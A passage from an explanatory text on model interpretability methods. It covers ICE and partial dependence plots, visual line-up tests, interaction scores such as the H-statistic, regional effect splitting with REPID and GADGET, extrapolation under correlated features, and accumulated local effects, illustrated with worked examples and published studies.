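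In the Boston model, Goldstein and colleagues coloured the centred curves by whether a tract's homes had more rooms than the median. Predicted prices tended to rise with the age of the homes in tracts above the median and fall in tracts below it.

Colouring the curves by a feature can also mislead. If all the newer buildings had lifts and none of the older ones did, colouring by year of construction would separate the floor curves just as well as colouring by lift, even though the rent model ignores the year. The colours show only which groups of cases have different curves. To find out whether the model responds to a feature, the analyst has to change that feature and see whether the curves change.

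Another example in the paper is a neural network that predicted tasters' scores for 5,000 Portuguese white wines from 11 chemical measurements. The PD curve for pH rose in a straight line, so less acidic wines appeared to get better scores. Colouring the ICE curves by alcohol content showed that this was mainly true of the stronger wines. For many of the weaker ones, the predicted score fell as pH increased and then recovered at high values. Between the lowest and highest pH, the predictions varied by roughly 40 per cent of the range of scores.

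The researchers had also marked each wine's actual pH with a dot on its curve, and there were no dots where the weaker wines' scores recovered. The model had no such wines to learn from, so the recovery was probably carried over from the stronger wines. These dots are useful on any ICE plot because each marks the only point on the curve that belongs to a real case. In one of the paper's simulations, a random forest's curves kept rising through a region with no data.

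### The depression trial

One of the paper's examples uses a clinical trial in which 156 depressed patients received either cognitive therapy (a form of one-to-one counselling) or the antidepressant paroxetine. After 15 weeks, their doctors measured symptoms on the Hamilton scale, where lower scores are better. A conventional analysis had found no significant difference between the treatments. Goldstein and colleagues trained an ensemble of trees on the treatment and 37 patient characteristics, then plotted ICE curves for the treatment.

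With only two treatments, each curve is a straight line between the model's predictions for one patient under therapy and under paroxetine. The PD line was flat, but many individual lines crossed. After centring, the predicted effect of receiving paroxetine instead of therapy ranged from −3 to +3 points. DeRubeis, Cohen and colleagues (2014), in *The Personalized Advantage Index*, count a difference of 3 points as clinically significant. Goldstein and colleagues coloured the lines by marital status and found that the model generally predicted better results with therapy for married patients and with paroxetine for unmarried ones.

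DeRubeis and colleagues reported the same pattern from a regression model, but they analysed the same trial, so their result doesn't independently confirm it. *A systematic review of predictors and moderators of treatment response*, which covers persistent forms of depression, lists four studies in which marital status neither predicted the outcome nor changed the effect of treatment. Those studies are a reason to test the pattern on new patients before using it, though they don't refute it, because they had different patients and compared different treatments.

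### The line-up test

The crossing lines in the trial are a fact about the trained model. Whether patients really respond differently is another matter, because a flexible model can learn interactions from noise. Goldstein and colleagues therefore adapted a test from Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, which works like a police line-up. A viewer looks at the real plot among decoys and tries to pick it out. For ICE plots, the decoys show what the same algorithm produces when the chosen feature has no interactions:

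1. Fit an additive model g(x_S) + h(x_C) to the real outcomes, where x_S is the chosen feature. Interactions among the other features are allowed. Record the fitted values and the residuals, which are the differences between the real outcomes and the fitted values.
2. Create artificial outcomes by adding randomly resampled residuals to the fitted values. If the size of the errors varies between cases, leave each residual in its place and shuffle only the plus and minus signs.
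3. Train the original algorithm on the artificial outcomes and draw its ICE plot. Any curves that are not parallel must come from noise or from the algorithm, since the artificial data contain no interaction with the chosen feature.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 19 decoys, and put the real plot in a random position among them.
5. Ask a viewer which of the 20 plots looks most different.

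If the real data contain no such interaction, the real plot is of the same kind as the others, and the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it. A correct choice is therefore significant at the 0.05 level. The viewer does not have to say in advance what kind of difference to look for.

In the line-up for the depression trial, the real plot stood out clearly, and Goldstein and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the treatment has the same effect on everyone. The test covers interactions with any of the 37 characteristics, so it does not single out marital status. In the line-up for pH in the wine data, the real plot had one of the widest spreads of curves, but one decoy looked very similar, and the researchers found only modest evidence of an interaction. The wine model's striking curves might be largely a product of the neural network.

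Buja and colleagues require that the viewer has not seen the real plot before, because people remember its details and recognize it even when nothing about it is unusual. These demonstrations do not meet that condition. Goldstein and colleagues had already studied both plots, and their readers see them in the paper before reaching the line-ups. For the trial, the difference is probably clear enough to convince a new viewer too, but the 0.05 can't be taken literally.

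Fresh viewers would solve this problem, and using several makes the test more sensitive. If two independent viewers both pick the real plot, the p-value falls to 0.05², or 0.0025. The p-value can be low even when most viewers miss the real plot. In an example from *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (2014), 12 of 72 people picked the real plot, and the p-value was 0.0077.

Viewers also differ in how readily they report a difference. Long and Kay (2024), in *Old Wine in a New Bottle?*, reanalysed an experiment on colour maps in which people could answer that they saw no difference. Two participants were about equally good at detecting real differences with most of the colour scales, but one chose "no difference" far more often. So if one viewer fails to pick out an ICE plot, that is only weak evidence that the feature has no interactions.

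*A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) summarizes a 2013 study of line-ups by Majumder, Hofmann and Cook, who considered a visual test generally unnecessary where a conventional one exists. Numerical measures of interaction exist, but line-ups remain useful for unexpected patterns that no measure was designed to detect.

### Too many curves

ICE plots become unreadable as the number of cases grows, and Padmanabhan and colleagues advise against using them for large numbers. Molnar suggests transparent lines or a random sample, and Goldstein and colleagues plotted only a fraction of the wines. Sampling can miss small groups. If 2 per cent of the cases have unusual curves, a random sample of 50 misses all of them with a probability of 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent.

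Analysts can instead plot summaries such as quantiles. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* points out that they then have to choose a summary and justify the choice, which the ICE plot was supposed to make unnecessary. Quantile bands can also hide the shapes of individual curves. For the simulated X₂, the bands would be narrow in the middle and wide at both ends, whether each case had a straight line or a V-shaped curve.

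An ICE plot also varies only one feature at a time. Varying two would produce a surface for each case, and the overlapping surfaces would hide one another. The curves can be coloured by a second feature, but the analyst has to guess which one to use. With 38 features, as in the trial, there are 38 plots and 37 possible colourings of each, or 1,406 combinations.

### One person's curve

A single highlighted curve is easy to mistake for a forecast of that person's future. Molnar's chapter plots the predicted probability of cervical cancer against age, with one curve per woman. Most of the curves rise at around 50, but those of a few women with a high predicted probability at a young age hardly change. The value at 50 on a 30-year-old woman's curve is the model's prediction for a 50-year-old whose other recorded risk factors are the same as hers are today. She could misread it as her own risk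 in 20 years, but some of those factors will have changed by then.

The treatment curves from the depression trial are a better basis for individual advice because the trial assigned treatments at random. Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend ICE plots for precision medicine, to check whether effects in the population apply to individuals. DeRubeis and colleagues give the example of an unmarried and unemployed 56-year-old with a predicted score of 13.0 after therapy and 18.6 after paroxetine. These predictions are the two ends of an ICE curve. The difference of 5.6 points appears to strongly favor therapy, but it is only slightly larger than the model's average error of 4.9 points in predicting patients' actual scores.

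Averages over many patients allow a fairer test, since individual errors partly cancel. DeRubeis and colleagues compared patients who happened to receive the treatment their model favoured with those who received the other. The model predicted an average advantage of 4.2 points, but the observed difference was 1.78 points, too small to rule out chance. Among the 60 per cent of patients with a predicted advantage of at least 3 points, the observed difference was 3.58 points, which was statistically significant.

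Kapelner, Bleich and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Personalized Medicine With Software*, developed a way to test whether choosing treatments with a model improves results for new patients. When they applied it to the depression trial, the expected gain over random assignment was 0.84 points, well below the 3-point threshold. This estimate may be too high, because the model's variables were chosen partly using earlier analyses of the same trial. Kapelner and colleagues stress that their confidence interval is for the average gain among future patients, not for any one patient's gain.

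## Interactions: measuring them and splitting the average

An ICE plot can show that a feature interacts with others, but an analyst may have to colour the curves by every other feature to find out which. Interaction scores speed up this search by measuring how strongly each pair of features interacts. Once the analyst knows what a feature interacts with, they can replace the single average curve with an average curve for each of a few groups of cases.

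### The H-statistic

If two features do not interact, their joint PD is the sum of their separate PDs, apart from a constant. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, turned this into a score, the H-statistic, which measures how far the joint PD departs from that sum:

H² = Σᵢ [PDⱼₖ(i) − PDⱼ(i) − PDₖ(i)]² / Σᵢ PDⱼₖ(i)²

The sums run over a set of points i, normally the cases in the data. Before computing them, the analyst shifts each PD so that it averages zero over those points. H² is then the share of the joint PD's variance that the separate curves do not explain, and it is 0 if the features do not interact.

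In the rent model, the joint PD for floor and lift is 520 + 20·floor·(2·lift − 1), the PD for floor is flat, and the PD for lift rises from 460 to 580. At the four flats, the centred values are:

| Flat | Joint PD | Floor PD | Lift PD | Joint minus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (floor 1, no lift) | −50 | 0 | −60 | 10 |
| B (floor 4, lift) | 50 | 0 | 60 | −10 |
| C (floor 2, no lift) | −70 | 0 | −60 | −10 |
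| D (floor 5, lift) | 70 | 0 | 60 | 10 |

The squares in the last column add up to 400 and those of the joint PD to 14,800, so H² is only about 0.03, even though a lift completely reverses the effect of the floor. If we evaluate the same PD functions on all eight combinations of the four floors with and without a lift, the sums become 8,000 and 36,800, and H² rises to about 0.22.

The difference comes from the mix of flats. Before centring, the interaction raises the joint PD above the sum of the separate effects by 40 euros for flats A and D and by 20 euros for B and C. All four gaps are positive because the high flats have lifts and the low ones do not. Centring removes the average gap of 30 euros as if it were part of the constant, leaving only 10 euros in either direction. The other four combinations, such as the fifth floor without a lift, have equally large negative gaps. The average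 gap over all eight combinations is therefore zero, so centring leaves the full 20 or 40 euros in place.

An interaction with a low H² can therefore still be strong for some combinations of feature values. The 0.03 is relevant to flats like those in the data, and the 0.22 to any floor, with or without a lift. Scores from different datasets are hard to compare for the same reason, even if the model is identical.

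### What else moves the score

H² also depends on effects unrelated to the interaction, because they increase the denominator. Adding 200·lift to the rent formula leaves the interaction unchanged, but H² on the eight combinations drops from 0.22 to 0.04.

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, found similar problems in simulations with linear models that contained the correct terms. In one, a feature interacted twice as strongly with x₁ as with x₃, but the separate effects were small and H was close to 1 for both pairs. In another, the two interactions were equally strong, but a correlation of about 0.9 between the feature and x₁ lowered H for that pair.

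A small denominator can also turn noise into a high score. If the joint PD is almost flat, tiny fluctuations make up a large share of its variance. To avoid this, *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (Inglis, Parnell and Hurley, 2021) drops the denominator and takes the square root of the average squared gap. The result is in the units of the prediction. For floor and lift, it is 10 euros on the four flats and about 32 euros on the eight combinations. This makes it easier to interpret, but it still depends on the choice of points, and correlated features can still inflate it.

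Correlation between features can also lead the model to learn an interaction that does not exist in the world. If x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal in every row, x₁² and x₁·x₂ give nearly the same predictions, so the training algorithm could fit either one. If it fits the product, H² would correctly indicate an interaction in the model, but an analyst would be wrong to treat that interaction as a fact about the data.

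Friedman and Popescu address this with artificial outcomes that contain no interactions, much like the decoys in the line-up test for ICE plots. They retrain the algorithm on these outcomes and recompute H to see what scores it produces when no interactions exist. They tested the method on 5,000 simulated cases with 100 features, only eight of which affected the outcome. After subtracting the average score across ten artificial datasets, they found strong interactions for the three features multiplied together in the formula that generated the outcome, and weaker ones for another interacting pair. The three features with purely additive effects showed none.

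The calculation is slow because the number of predictions needed for each pair of features grows with the square of the number of cases. With 1,000 cases, computing the joint PD at every case takes a million predictions, and ten features form 45 pairs. Analysts therefore usually work with a sample of cases and accept noisier scores.

### All pairs in one display

A model with 17 features has 136 pairs of features, too many to inspect one by one. Inglis and colleagues use a square heatmap, with the importance score of each feature on the diagonal and the interaction score of each pair in the other cells. A feature can have a low importance score and still interact strongly with others, which is easy to miss when importance and interactions are shown in separate bar charts.

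The order of the rows and columns affects how easy the plot is to read. The software first clusters features that interact, then moves important and strongly interacting ones towards the top left corner. For a random forest that predicted the number of new students at 777 US colleges, this ordering brought together three important features that interacted: full-time undergraduates, applications received and applicants accepted. The same cells were hard to pick out in the original order.

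A second display uses plots to show what an interaction looks like, which a score cannot do. *vivid* (Inglis, Parnell and Hurley, 2022) describes an R package that draws both displays. Its plot matrix has the PD and ICE curves for each feature on the diagonal, the joint PD for each pair on one side, and scatterplots of the data on the other. For the rent model, the joint PD for floor and lift would reveal the reversal behind the level curve for floor, and the matching scatterplot would show that every high flat has a lift. A more compact layout includes only the pairs with high interaction scores.

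These displays show interactions between only two features at a time. If the effect of floor depended on lift and neighbourhood together, the analyst would see two separate pairs and might miss the three-way interaction. Friedman and Popescu define a version of H for three features, but it requires joint PDs for every triple.

### Splitting the average into regions

Regional effect plots replace one PD curve with several, each for a group of cases with similar ICE curves. The REPID method of Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio finds the groups with a decision tree, in four steps:

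1. Subtract from each ICE curve its own average over the grid, so that only differences in shape remain.
2. At every grid value, take the squared distance between each centred curve and the group's average curve. Add up these distances over all curves and grid values. The total is 0 if all the curves have the same shape.
3. Try dividing the cases at each threshold of every other feature, and compute the total for both halves. Keep the split with the smallest sum.
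4. Repeat the search within each half.

For floor in the rent model, with a grid of 1, 2, 4 and 5, the centred curves of flats A and C are 40, 20, −20 and −40. Those of B and D have the same values with the signs reversed. The average curve is zero everywhere, and each curve's squared differences from it sum to 4,000, for a total of 16,000. Splitting by area puts one rising and one falling curve in each half, so the total stays at 16,000. Splitting by lift reduces it to 0 and replaces the flat PD line with two regional PD curves, one falling by 20 euros per floor for flats without a lift and the other rising by 20 for flats with one.

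Each curve now has the right shape for every flat in its region. Unlike tools that cluster the curves first and find a description afterwards, REPID forms only groups that a simple rule can define. The curve for flats without a lift still extends to the fifth floor, where the data contain no such flats.

Herbinger and colleagues prove that the total depends only on interactions with the chosen feature, so large separate effects cannot distort it as they distort H². The share of the original total that the splits remove works like R² in regression. A feature's interaction score is the sum of the reductions from all splits on that feature.

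In a simulation used to test REPID, the slope of the outcome with respect to x₂ was −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on x₁ and x₃. The model was a random forest trained on 500 cases with six features. REPID split the data first by x₃, which had the larger influence on the slope, and then split both groups by x₁. The four resulting regions matched the four slopes, and the splits removed 97.5 per cent of the differences in shape between the ICE curves.

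Real data are harder to split cleanly. In a model of survival on the Titanic, the PD curve for age fell until about 20 and then levelled off. REPID separated the passengers by sex, class and fare. For men and boys in the middle and lower classes, predicted survival fell steeply from birth until the age of 20 to 30, but for women in the upper and middle classes it stayed high at all ages. Splitting the passengers into these regions removed 64 per cent of the differences between the ICE curves, so the curves within each region still varied considerably.

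### When to stop splitting

If the tree kept splitting until every case had its own region, it would reproduce the ICE plot. Analysts can limit the tree's depth, require a minimum number of cases per region, or accept a split only if its improvement is at least a set fraction of the previous split's. Herbinger and colleagues mostly used fractions of 15 to 20 per cent. They give no universal setting, because deeper trees capture weaker interactions but are harder to read.

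The number of regions a model needs also depends on the form of the interaction. A lift is either present or absent, so one split was enough. For the product x₁·x₂, the slope with respect to x₁ changes gradually with x₂. If x₂ is evenly spread, splitting its range into k equal regions leaves 1/k² of the differences, or 25 per cent with two regions and about 6 per cent with four. The boundaries are then a convenience for the reader, since the model does not change abruptly at them.

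### One set of regions for several features

REPID grows a separate tree for each feature, so understanding five features may mean remembering five different groupings. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) solves this with GADGET, which adds up the totals for all features of interest and looks for splits that reduce the sum. REPID is the special case with one feature of interest. GADGET also works with SHAP values and with accumulated local effects (ALE), which use only small changes around each case's actual value.

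Splitting the data into regions can show where a gap is largest, which an average hides. In one application, the researchers trained a model on risk ratings from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using data on 3,373 people. On average, the predicted risk was only slightly higher for African-American defendants than for white ones. GADGET divided the defendants by age and then by number of previous offences, which removed 86 per cent of the differences in curve shape. The gap in predicted risk between the two ethnic groups was larger among people over 32 with many previous offences and among younger people with few. The finding applies to the researchers' model and does not show how COMPAS itself works.

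In a model of hourly bike rentals, a single split between working days and other days removed 88 per cent of the differences for the two features of interest, hour and working day. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and around midday and afternoon on other days.

### Unstable splits and too many regions

Small changes in the data can change a decision tree's first split, and all later splits depend on it. Correlated features make this worse because one can stand in for another. In the rent example, GADGET's total for all three features is 24,000: 16,000 for floor, 8,000 for lift and 0 for area. Splitting by lift reduces the total to 0. Splitting between the second and fourth floors reduces it almost as much, to 800, because both low flats lack a lift and both high ones have one. In a trained model, modest errors could change which split is chosen, and the reader would see regions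 defined by floor instead of by lift.

Herbinger and colleagues measured how often this happens in a simulation where x₃ determined whether the effect of x₁ was positive or negative. They ran it 30 times at each level of correlation between the two features. Up to a correlation of 0.7, GADGET always split by x₃. At 0.9, with a neural network and PD curves, it split by x₁ first in 30 per cent of the runs. It split by x₃ first in every run with ALE and in 97 per cent of runs with SHAP.

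This is consistent with the REPID paper's proof that correlation between the chosen feature and the others does not influence the splits, because the proof takes the model's ICE curves as given. When features are strongly correlated, those curves run through combinations absent from the neural network's training data, where its predictions can be erratic. With a model that had the correct form, the PD version chose wrongly in only one of 30 runs.

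The number of regions varies too. In a simulation with five true regions, GADGET with PD curves, applied to a random forest, found between 2 and 11 regions over 30 runs, with a median of 5. REPID's interaction scores were stable across repeated simulations, but this does not guarantee that the region boundaries are stable. A sensible check is to retrain the model on resampled data and see whether the first split stays the same.

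To reduce spurious splits, the researchers screen the features with a procedure called PINT. They repeatedly shuffle the outcomes, retrain the model and record how much the ICE curves for each feature differ in shape. A feature passes if its curves differ more in the real model than in about 95 per cent of the shuffled runs. In a simulation where x₃ was almost a copy of the interacting feature x₂, GADGET made some splits on x₃ without the screening but none with it.

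PINT shuffles the outcomes, which removes every effect, whereas Friedman and Popescu's artificial data keep the additive effects. PINT can therefore flag a false interaction when features depend strongly on one another and that interaction is easier to learn than the true effect. It can also miss useful features. In the bike model, temperature did not pass the test, but splitting by temperature with GADGET removed another 15 per cent of the differences between the curves for hour.

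Even a successful split leaves many curves to read. In a spam filter, screening cut the features from 57 to 12, and GADGET found five regions that removed 67 per cent of the differences. This leaves 12 plots instead of 57, but each has five curves, for a total of 60. Each regional curve also averages fewer cases than the global one. A split is most useful when it removes a large share of the differences and the groups are meaningful to the reader, as with working days and days off.

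### Importance scores from ICE curves

Greenwell and colleagues measure importance by the standard deviation of the PD curve, which gave floor a score of 0. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025) instead take the standard deviation of each ICE curve and then average the results, so rising and falling curves no longer cancel. In the rent model, each floor curve has a standard deviation of about 37 euros, so floor now scores about 37. Area stays at 170 because all its curves are parallel.

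The new score can never be smaller than the PD score, since an average of curves cannot vary more than the curves do on average. If the two scores are equal, the PD represents the size of the effect well. A large gap means that effects cancel. For the formula from Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, in which x₃ switches the slope of x₂ between −5 and +5, the scores are:

| Feature | PD score | ICE score | Spread of ICE scores |
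|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.000 |
| x₂ | 0.003 | 2.908 | 0.000 |
| x₃ | 0.010 | 2.505 | 1.449 |

The PD score ranks x₁ first, and the ICE score correctly ranks it last. Palar and colleagues propose the spread in the last column as a sign of interaction, but it is zero for x₂, which has one of the strongest interactions possible. All the curves for x₂ are equally steep, and the standard deviation doesn't depend on their direction. The gap between the PD and ICE scores is the better sign of interaction here.

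A third index correlates each ICE curve with the PD curve to show whether interactions change the direction or shape of an effect. It is undefined when the PD is flat, so it also fails for x₂. In a model of wind turbine loads, the effect of wind speed by this measure had much the same pattern under all conditions, while the effects of wind direction and wave height varied more. The two least important inputs had the most variable patterns, but their effects were too small to matter, so the index is useful only alongside the importance score.

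None of these indices shows which other feature is involved in an interaction. They also assume independent inputs, which is reasonable when engineers choose which input combinations to simulate but rarely holds for data on flats or patients.

### Varying several features for one case

An ICE curve can also miss what happens to a single case when two features change together. Moving flat A from the first floor to the fifth lowers its predicted rent by 80 euros, and adding a lift raises it by 40. Doing both raises it by 120.

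*Explaining Machine Learning Predictive Models through Conditional Expectation Methods* (Ruiz-España, Arnal and colleagues, 2026) extends ICE to changes in several features at once with a method called MUCE. It moves the chosen feature up and down in small steps from the case's own value. At each step it also tries small changes to the other features. It builds one curve from the changes that raise the prediction most and another from those that lower it most. The distance between the two curves shows how much the prediction can vary near that case. Trying every combination would take far more predictions, so the method searches greedily, building each step on the best result so far.

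In a test with two features, the model put a case in the positive class, and changing either feature alone within 5 per cent of its range did not change the class. The ICE curve for the first feature was completely flat, but the predicted probability fell sharply when MUCE increased that feature and decreased the other. Where the first feature increased, the average gap between the highest and lowest curves was 0.62.

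The greedy search can get stuck. In the same test, one curve meant to show the highest predictions lay below the ordinary ICE curve. The researchers call the average gap "uncertainty", but it measures how sensitive the prediction is to changes in the inputs, not how likely the prediction is to be wrong.

The gap also depends heavily on which changes count as small. For one district in a model of Californian house values, the gap was 0.87 for five of the seven features, almost the full range of a probability. The search could switch the district to any income category. When income was the chosen feature, the search could not change it at each step, and the gap fell to 0.23. The 0.87 therefore probably reflects large changes in income more than fragility close to the actual district. Like PD and ICE, the method can create combinations of values that no real district has.

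## Correlated features and predictions where there are no data

When two features are correlated, changing one while holding the other fixed produces unusual and sometimes impossible cases. The model still returns a prediction for each case, and a PD curve gives that prediction the same weight as any other. Making predictions for combinations of features that are rare or absent in the data is called extrapolation.

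### A fifth floor without a lift

In the rent example, the flats on floors 1 and 2 have no lift and those on floors 4 and 5 have one. So half of the 16 predictions behind the floor curves are for a low floor with a lift or a high floor without one. One of these is the prediction of 540 euros for flat C on the fifth floor without a lift.

The data do not support this number over others. Suppose training had instead produced a model that ignores the lift, takes off 20 euros per floor up to the third floor and adds 20 euros per floor above it. The two models agree on all four flats, but the second one predicts 740 euros for flat C on the fifth floor. Their PD curves differ as well:

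| Floor | PD, original model | PD, model that ignores the lift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520 | 500 |
| 2 | 520 | 480 |
| 4 | 520 | 600 |
| 5 | 520 | 620 |

Each curve describes its own model correctly. But testing the models on more flats of the same kind would not show which curve is closer to the truth about rents, because the test data would also lack flats on high floors without a lift.

Astronomers have the same problem when they use models to infer the gases in a distant planet's atmosphere from its spectrum, because the values at different wavelengths are closely linked by physics. In *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes*, Clarke, Yip and Nikolaou (2026) point out that changing one value at a time easily produces a physically impossible spectrum. Their method changes the spectrum in ways that preserve these correlations.

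### A simulation with an empty quadrant

Goldstein and colleagues show how an ICE plot can expose extrapolation. They simulated 1,000 cases from the formula

Y = 10·X₁² + 1[X₂ ≥ 0] + noise

with both features between −1 and 1. A third of the cases fell in each of three quadrants, and none had positive values of both features. They trained a random forest, drew the ICE curves for X₁ and marked each case's actual X₁ with a dot.

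The dots cover the whole range of X₁ on the curves for cases with negative X₂, but stop at X₁ = 0 on the curves for cases with positive X₂. Those curves keep rising beyond that point, roughly in proportion to X₁², apparently because the forest applied the pattern it had learned from the cases with negative X₂. These predictions would be about right if the formula also held in the empty quadrant, but there are no data there to confirm them, and a different algorithm would probably have produced different ones.

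The gap is easy to see only when the curves are separated by X₂, because in a single plot the dots for cases with negative X₂ fill the right-hand side. An analyst with dozens of features has to find the right one to separate by, just as when colouring curves to find an interaction.

The dots were also useful on real data. In a model of diabetes among 332 Pima Indians, predicted risk rose most steeply with skin thickness for a group of mainly younger people, but the dots showed that this rise was an extrapolation.

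### Hooker and Mentch's argument

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue against using PD plots, ICE plots and permutation importance on flexible models when the features are strongly related. Their argument has three premises:

1. All three methods give one feature new values while the other features keep theirs.
2. If the features depend on one another, many of the altered cases lie where the training data are sparse or absent. In a model that includes sex and pregnancy, for example, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.
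3. In such regions, a flexible model's predictions depend mostly on how its algorithm happens to extrapolate.

If all three premises are true, the resulting curves and scores partly reflect how the algorithm predicts where there are no data. The first premise follows from the definitions, and an analyst can check the second with a scatterplot. The third needs evidence, which Hooker and Mentch provide with simulations in which they know the right answer.

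In the simplest simulation, the outcome is x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ has no influence on it but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Random forests trained on 200 cases made predictions that depended almost entirely on x₁ where there were data, as they should. In the corners without data, the predictions also depended on x₂.

This happens because each tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the leaf that contains a point, and all the training cases lie near the diagonal. For the point x₁ = 0.9, x₂ = 0.1, the leaf in some trees extends up to cases where both features are about 0.9, so those trees predict about 0.9. In other trees it extends sideways to cases where both are about 0.1, so they predict about 0.1. The forest averages these predictions, so lowering x₂ from 0.9 to 0.1 appears to lower the outcome, although x₂ has no effect on it.

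Neural networks failed in a different way. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on data from the same formula and found that their predictions differed sharply from one another in regions away from the data. Much of the shape of a single network's PD curve could therefore be due to chance.

Correlation alone does not cause the problem. Hooker and Mentch prove that the PD and ICE curves of a linear regression are straight lines with the correct slope, however strongly the features are correlated. A linear model also extrapolates, but its slopes are necessarily the same in regions without data as they are elsewhere.

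A larger simulation tested how correlation between features affects importance rankings. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features, and x₁ to x₅ each had a weight of 1. With independent features, forests, neural networks and linear regression all ranked the features correctly. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, forests and networks ranked them above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear regression still ranked the features correctly. In a variant, more data removed the exaggeration when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

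The evidence about curves is more mixed. In the ten-feature simulation, correlation made the networks' PD curves more variable and their ICE curves deviate widely from the true line. But the forests' PD curves looked no worse with correlated features than with independent ones.

For importance scores, Hooker and Mentch recommend retraining the model without the feature, or drawing its new values only from those that are plausible given the other features. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) warns that unrestricted permutation can create impossible records, such as children who are retired. It compares three ways of drawing plausible values and reports that they are much better than unrestricted permutation at finding the variables that matter.

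These alternatives also measure something different. If a table gives area in both square metres and square feet, removing either column does not reduce accuracy, so each appears unimportant. This makes Hooker and Mentch's real-data example, a forest that predicted hourly bike rentals, harder to interpret. Temperature ranked as important under the usual shuffling but as quite unimportant when they retrained the forest after shuffling. Extrapolation could explain the difference, but so could other columns that contain much of the same information.

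Curves are harder to fix. An analyst can draw each ICE curve only over values plausible for that case, but this requires estimating which values are plausible. Averaging these partial curves would not give a reliable PD curve, because the set of cases being averaged would change with the value of x₁. The result could attribute the effect of x₂ to x₁, as the conditional average does.

### Accumulated local effects

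Apley avoids this fault by averaging changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. The accumulated local effects (ALE) curve is

ALE(v) = ∫ E[∂f(z, X_C)/∂z | X_S = z] dz − c, with the integral running from z₀ to v

Here ∂f/∂z is the slope of the prediction with respect to the chosen feature. The formula averages this slope over the cases where that feature equals z, then adds up the averages from z₀, near the bottom of the feature's range, to v. The constant c centres the curve so that it averages zero over the data.

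In practice, the calculation uses small steps instead of slopes, so it also works for trees:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals, usually with about the same number of cases in each.
2. For each case, make two predictions, with the feature set to the upper and lower ends of the interval that contains the case. Subtract the second from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
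4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Subtract the constant.

For floor in the rent model, with intervals from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 5, the steps give:

| Interval | Flats | Change for each flat | Average | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floors 1 to 2 | A, C | −20, −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Floors 2 to 5 | B, D | +60, +60 | +60 | +40 |

The uncentred ALE curve is 0 at floor 1, −20 at floor 2 and +40 at floor 5, while the PD curve is flat. The ALE curve shows that the predicted rent falls with each floor among the low flats, which have no lift, and rises among the high flats, which have one.

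Taking differences within a case removes the influence of the other features. In the second rent model from earlier, 8·area + 100·lift, changing the floor alone never changes a prediction, so the ALE curve for floor is zero everywhere, unlike the conditional average.

Apley tested the method on 200 simulated cases in which x₁ and x₂ were nearly equal and the outcome was x₁ + x₂². For a regression tree with 100 leaves, the PD curve for x₁ was far too high at low values because it used predictions from a corner with no data, where the tree overestimated the outcome. The ALE curves were close to the true effects, a line for x₁ and a parabola for x₂.

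Neural networks trained on a noisy version of the data achieved close to the best possible accuracy, with a cross-validated R² of 0.965 to 0.975 against a theoretical value of 0.972. But over 50 repetitions, many of their PD curves were too inaccurate to be useful, while the ALE curves were close to the truth every time. Good test accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a PD curve is reliable.

The choice between PD and ALE does not always matter. Apley also trained boosted trees on US census data about 30,162 people to predict who earned more than 50,000 dollars, and the PD and ALE curves were nearly identical. ALE took about 9 seconds per curve, compared with 9 minutes for PD, because it needs only two predictions per case regardless of the number of intervals. For trees, the fast exact PD algorithms described earlier have since removed much of this speed advantage.

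### What ALE costs

The result depends on the choice of intervals. If floor is split into intervals from 1 to 4 and from 4 to 5, flats A, B and C fall in the first, with changes of −60, +60 and −60 euros. Their average is −20, flat D adds 20, and the curve ends at 0 instead of +40. With a single interval from 1 to 5, all the effects cancel and the curve is flat, like the PD curve.

Narrower intervals reduce this error but leave fewer cases in each. With 1,000 cases and 50 intervals, each average uses 20 cases, while every point on a PD curve uses all 1,000. In *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) show that the error from interval width disappears as the intervals shrink, but in their simulations ALE estimates were particularly sensitive to sample size.

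ALE also extrapolates within an interval. The calculation above puts flats B and D on the second floor with a lift, a combination that is not in the data. Narrower intervals would not fully solve this, since there are no flats on the third floor. The rent model that ignores the lift would have an ALE curve ending at +120 instead of +40, so ALE can't show which model to believe either.

Another drawback is that ALE has no curves for individual cases, because each flat contributes only one difference in one interval. ALE therefore has no equivalent of an ICE plot to show how much the cases vary.

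Interactions make ALE curves harder to read. Suppose moving a flat from the first floor to the fifth raises its predicted rent by 80 euros if there is a lift and lowers it by 80 euros if there isn't. The ALE curve for floor joins changes measured on different flats, so it can show a rise of 40 euros that doesn't apply to any single flat. A reader might still take it as the effect of moving one flat up four floors.

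The same thing happens with the model f = x₁·x₂, where both features average zero and are positively correlated. The PD for x₁ is flat. The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which tends to have the same sign as x₁, so the ALE curve is a parabola. Apley considers it unclear which curve is more meaningful and advises against interpreting either without the plot for the pair of features.

ALE plots for pairs of features can also mislead, because they show only the interaction and leave out each feature's separate effect. In the census model, the plot for age and working hours falls by 0.5 in log-odds for 75-year-olds as weekly hours increase from 35 to 80. Adding back the separate effect of hours turns this into an increase of about 0.6. A reader who saw only the plot could wrongly conclude that longer hours lower a 75-year-old's predicted chance of a high income.

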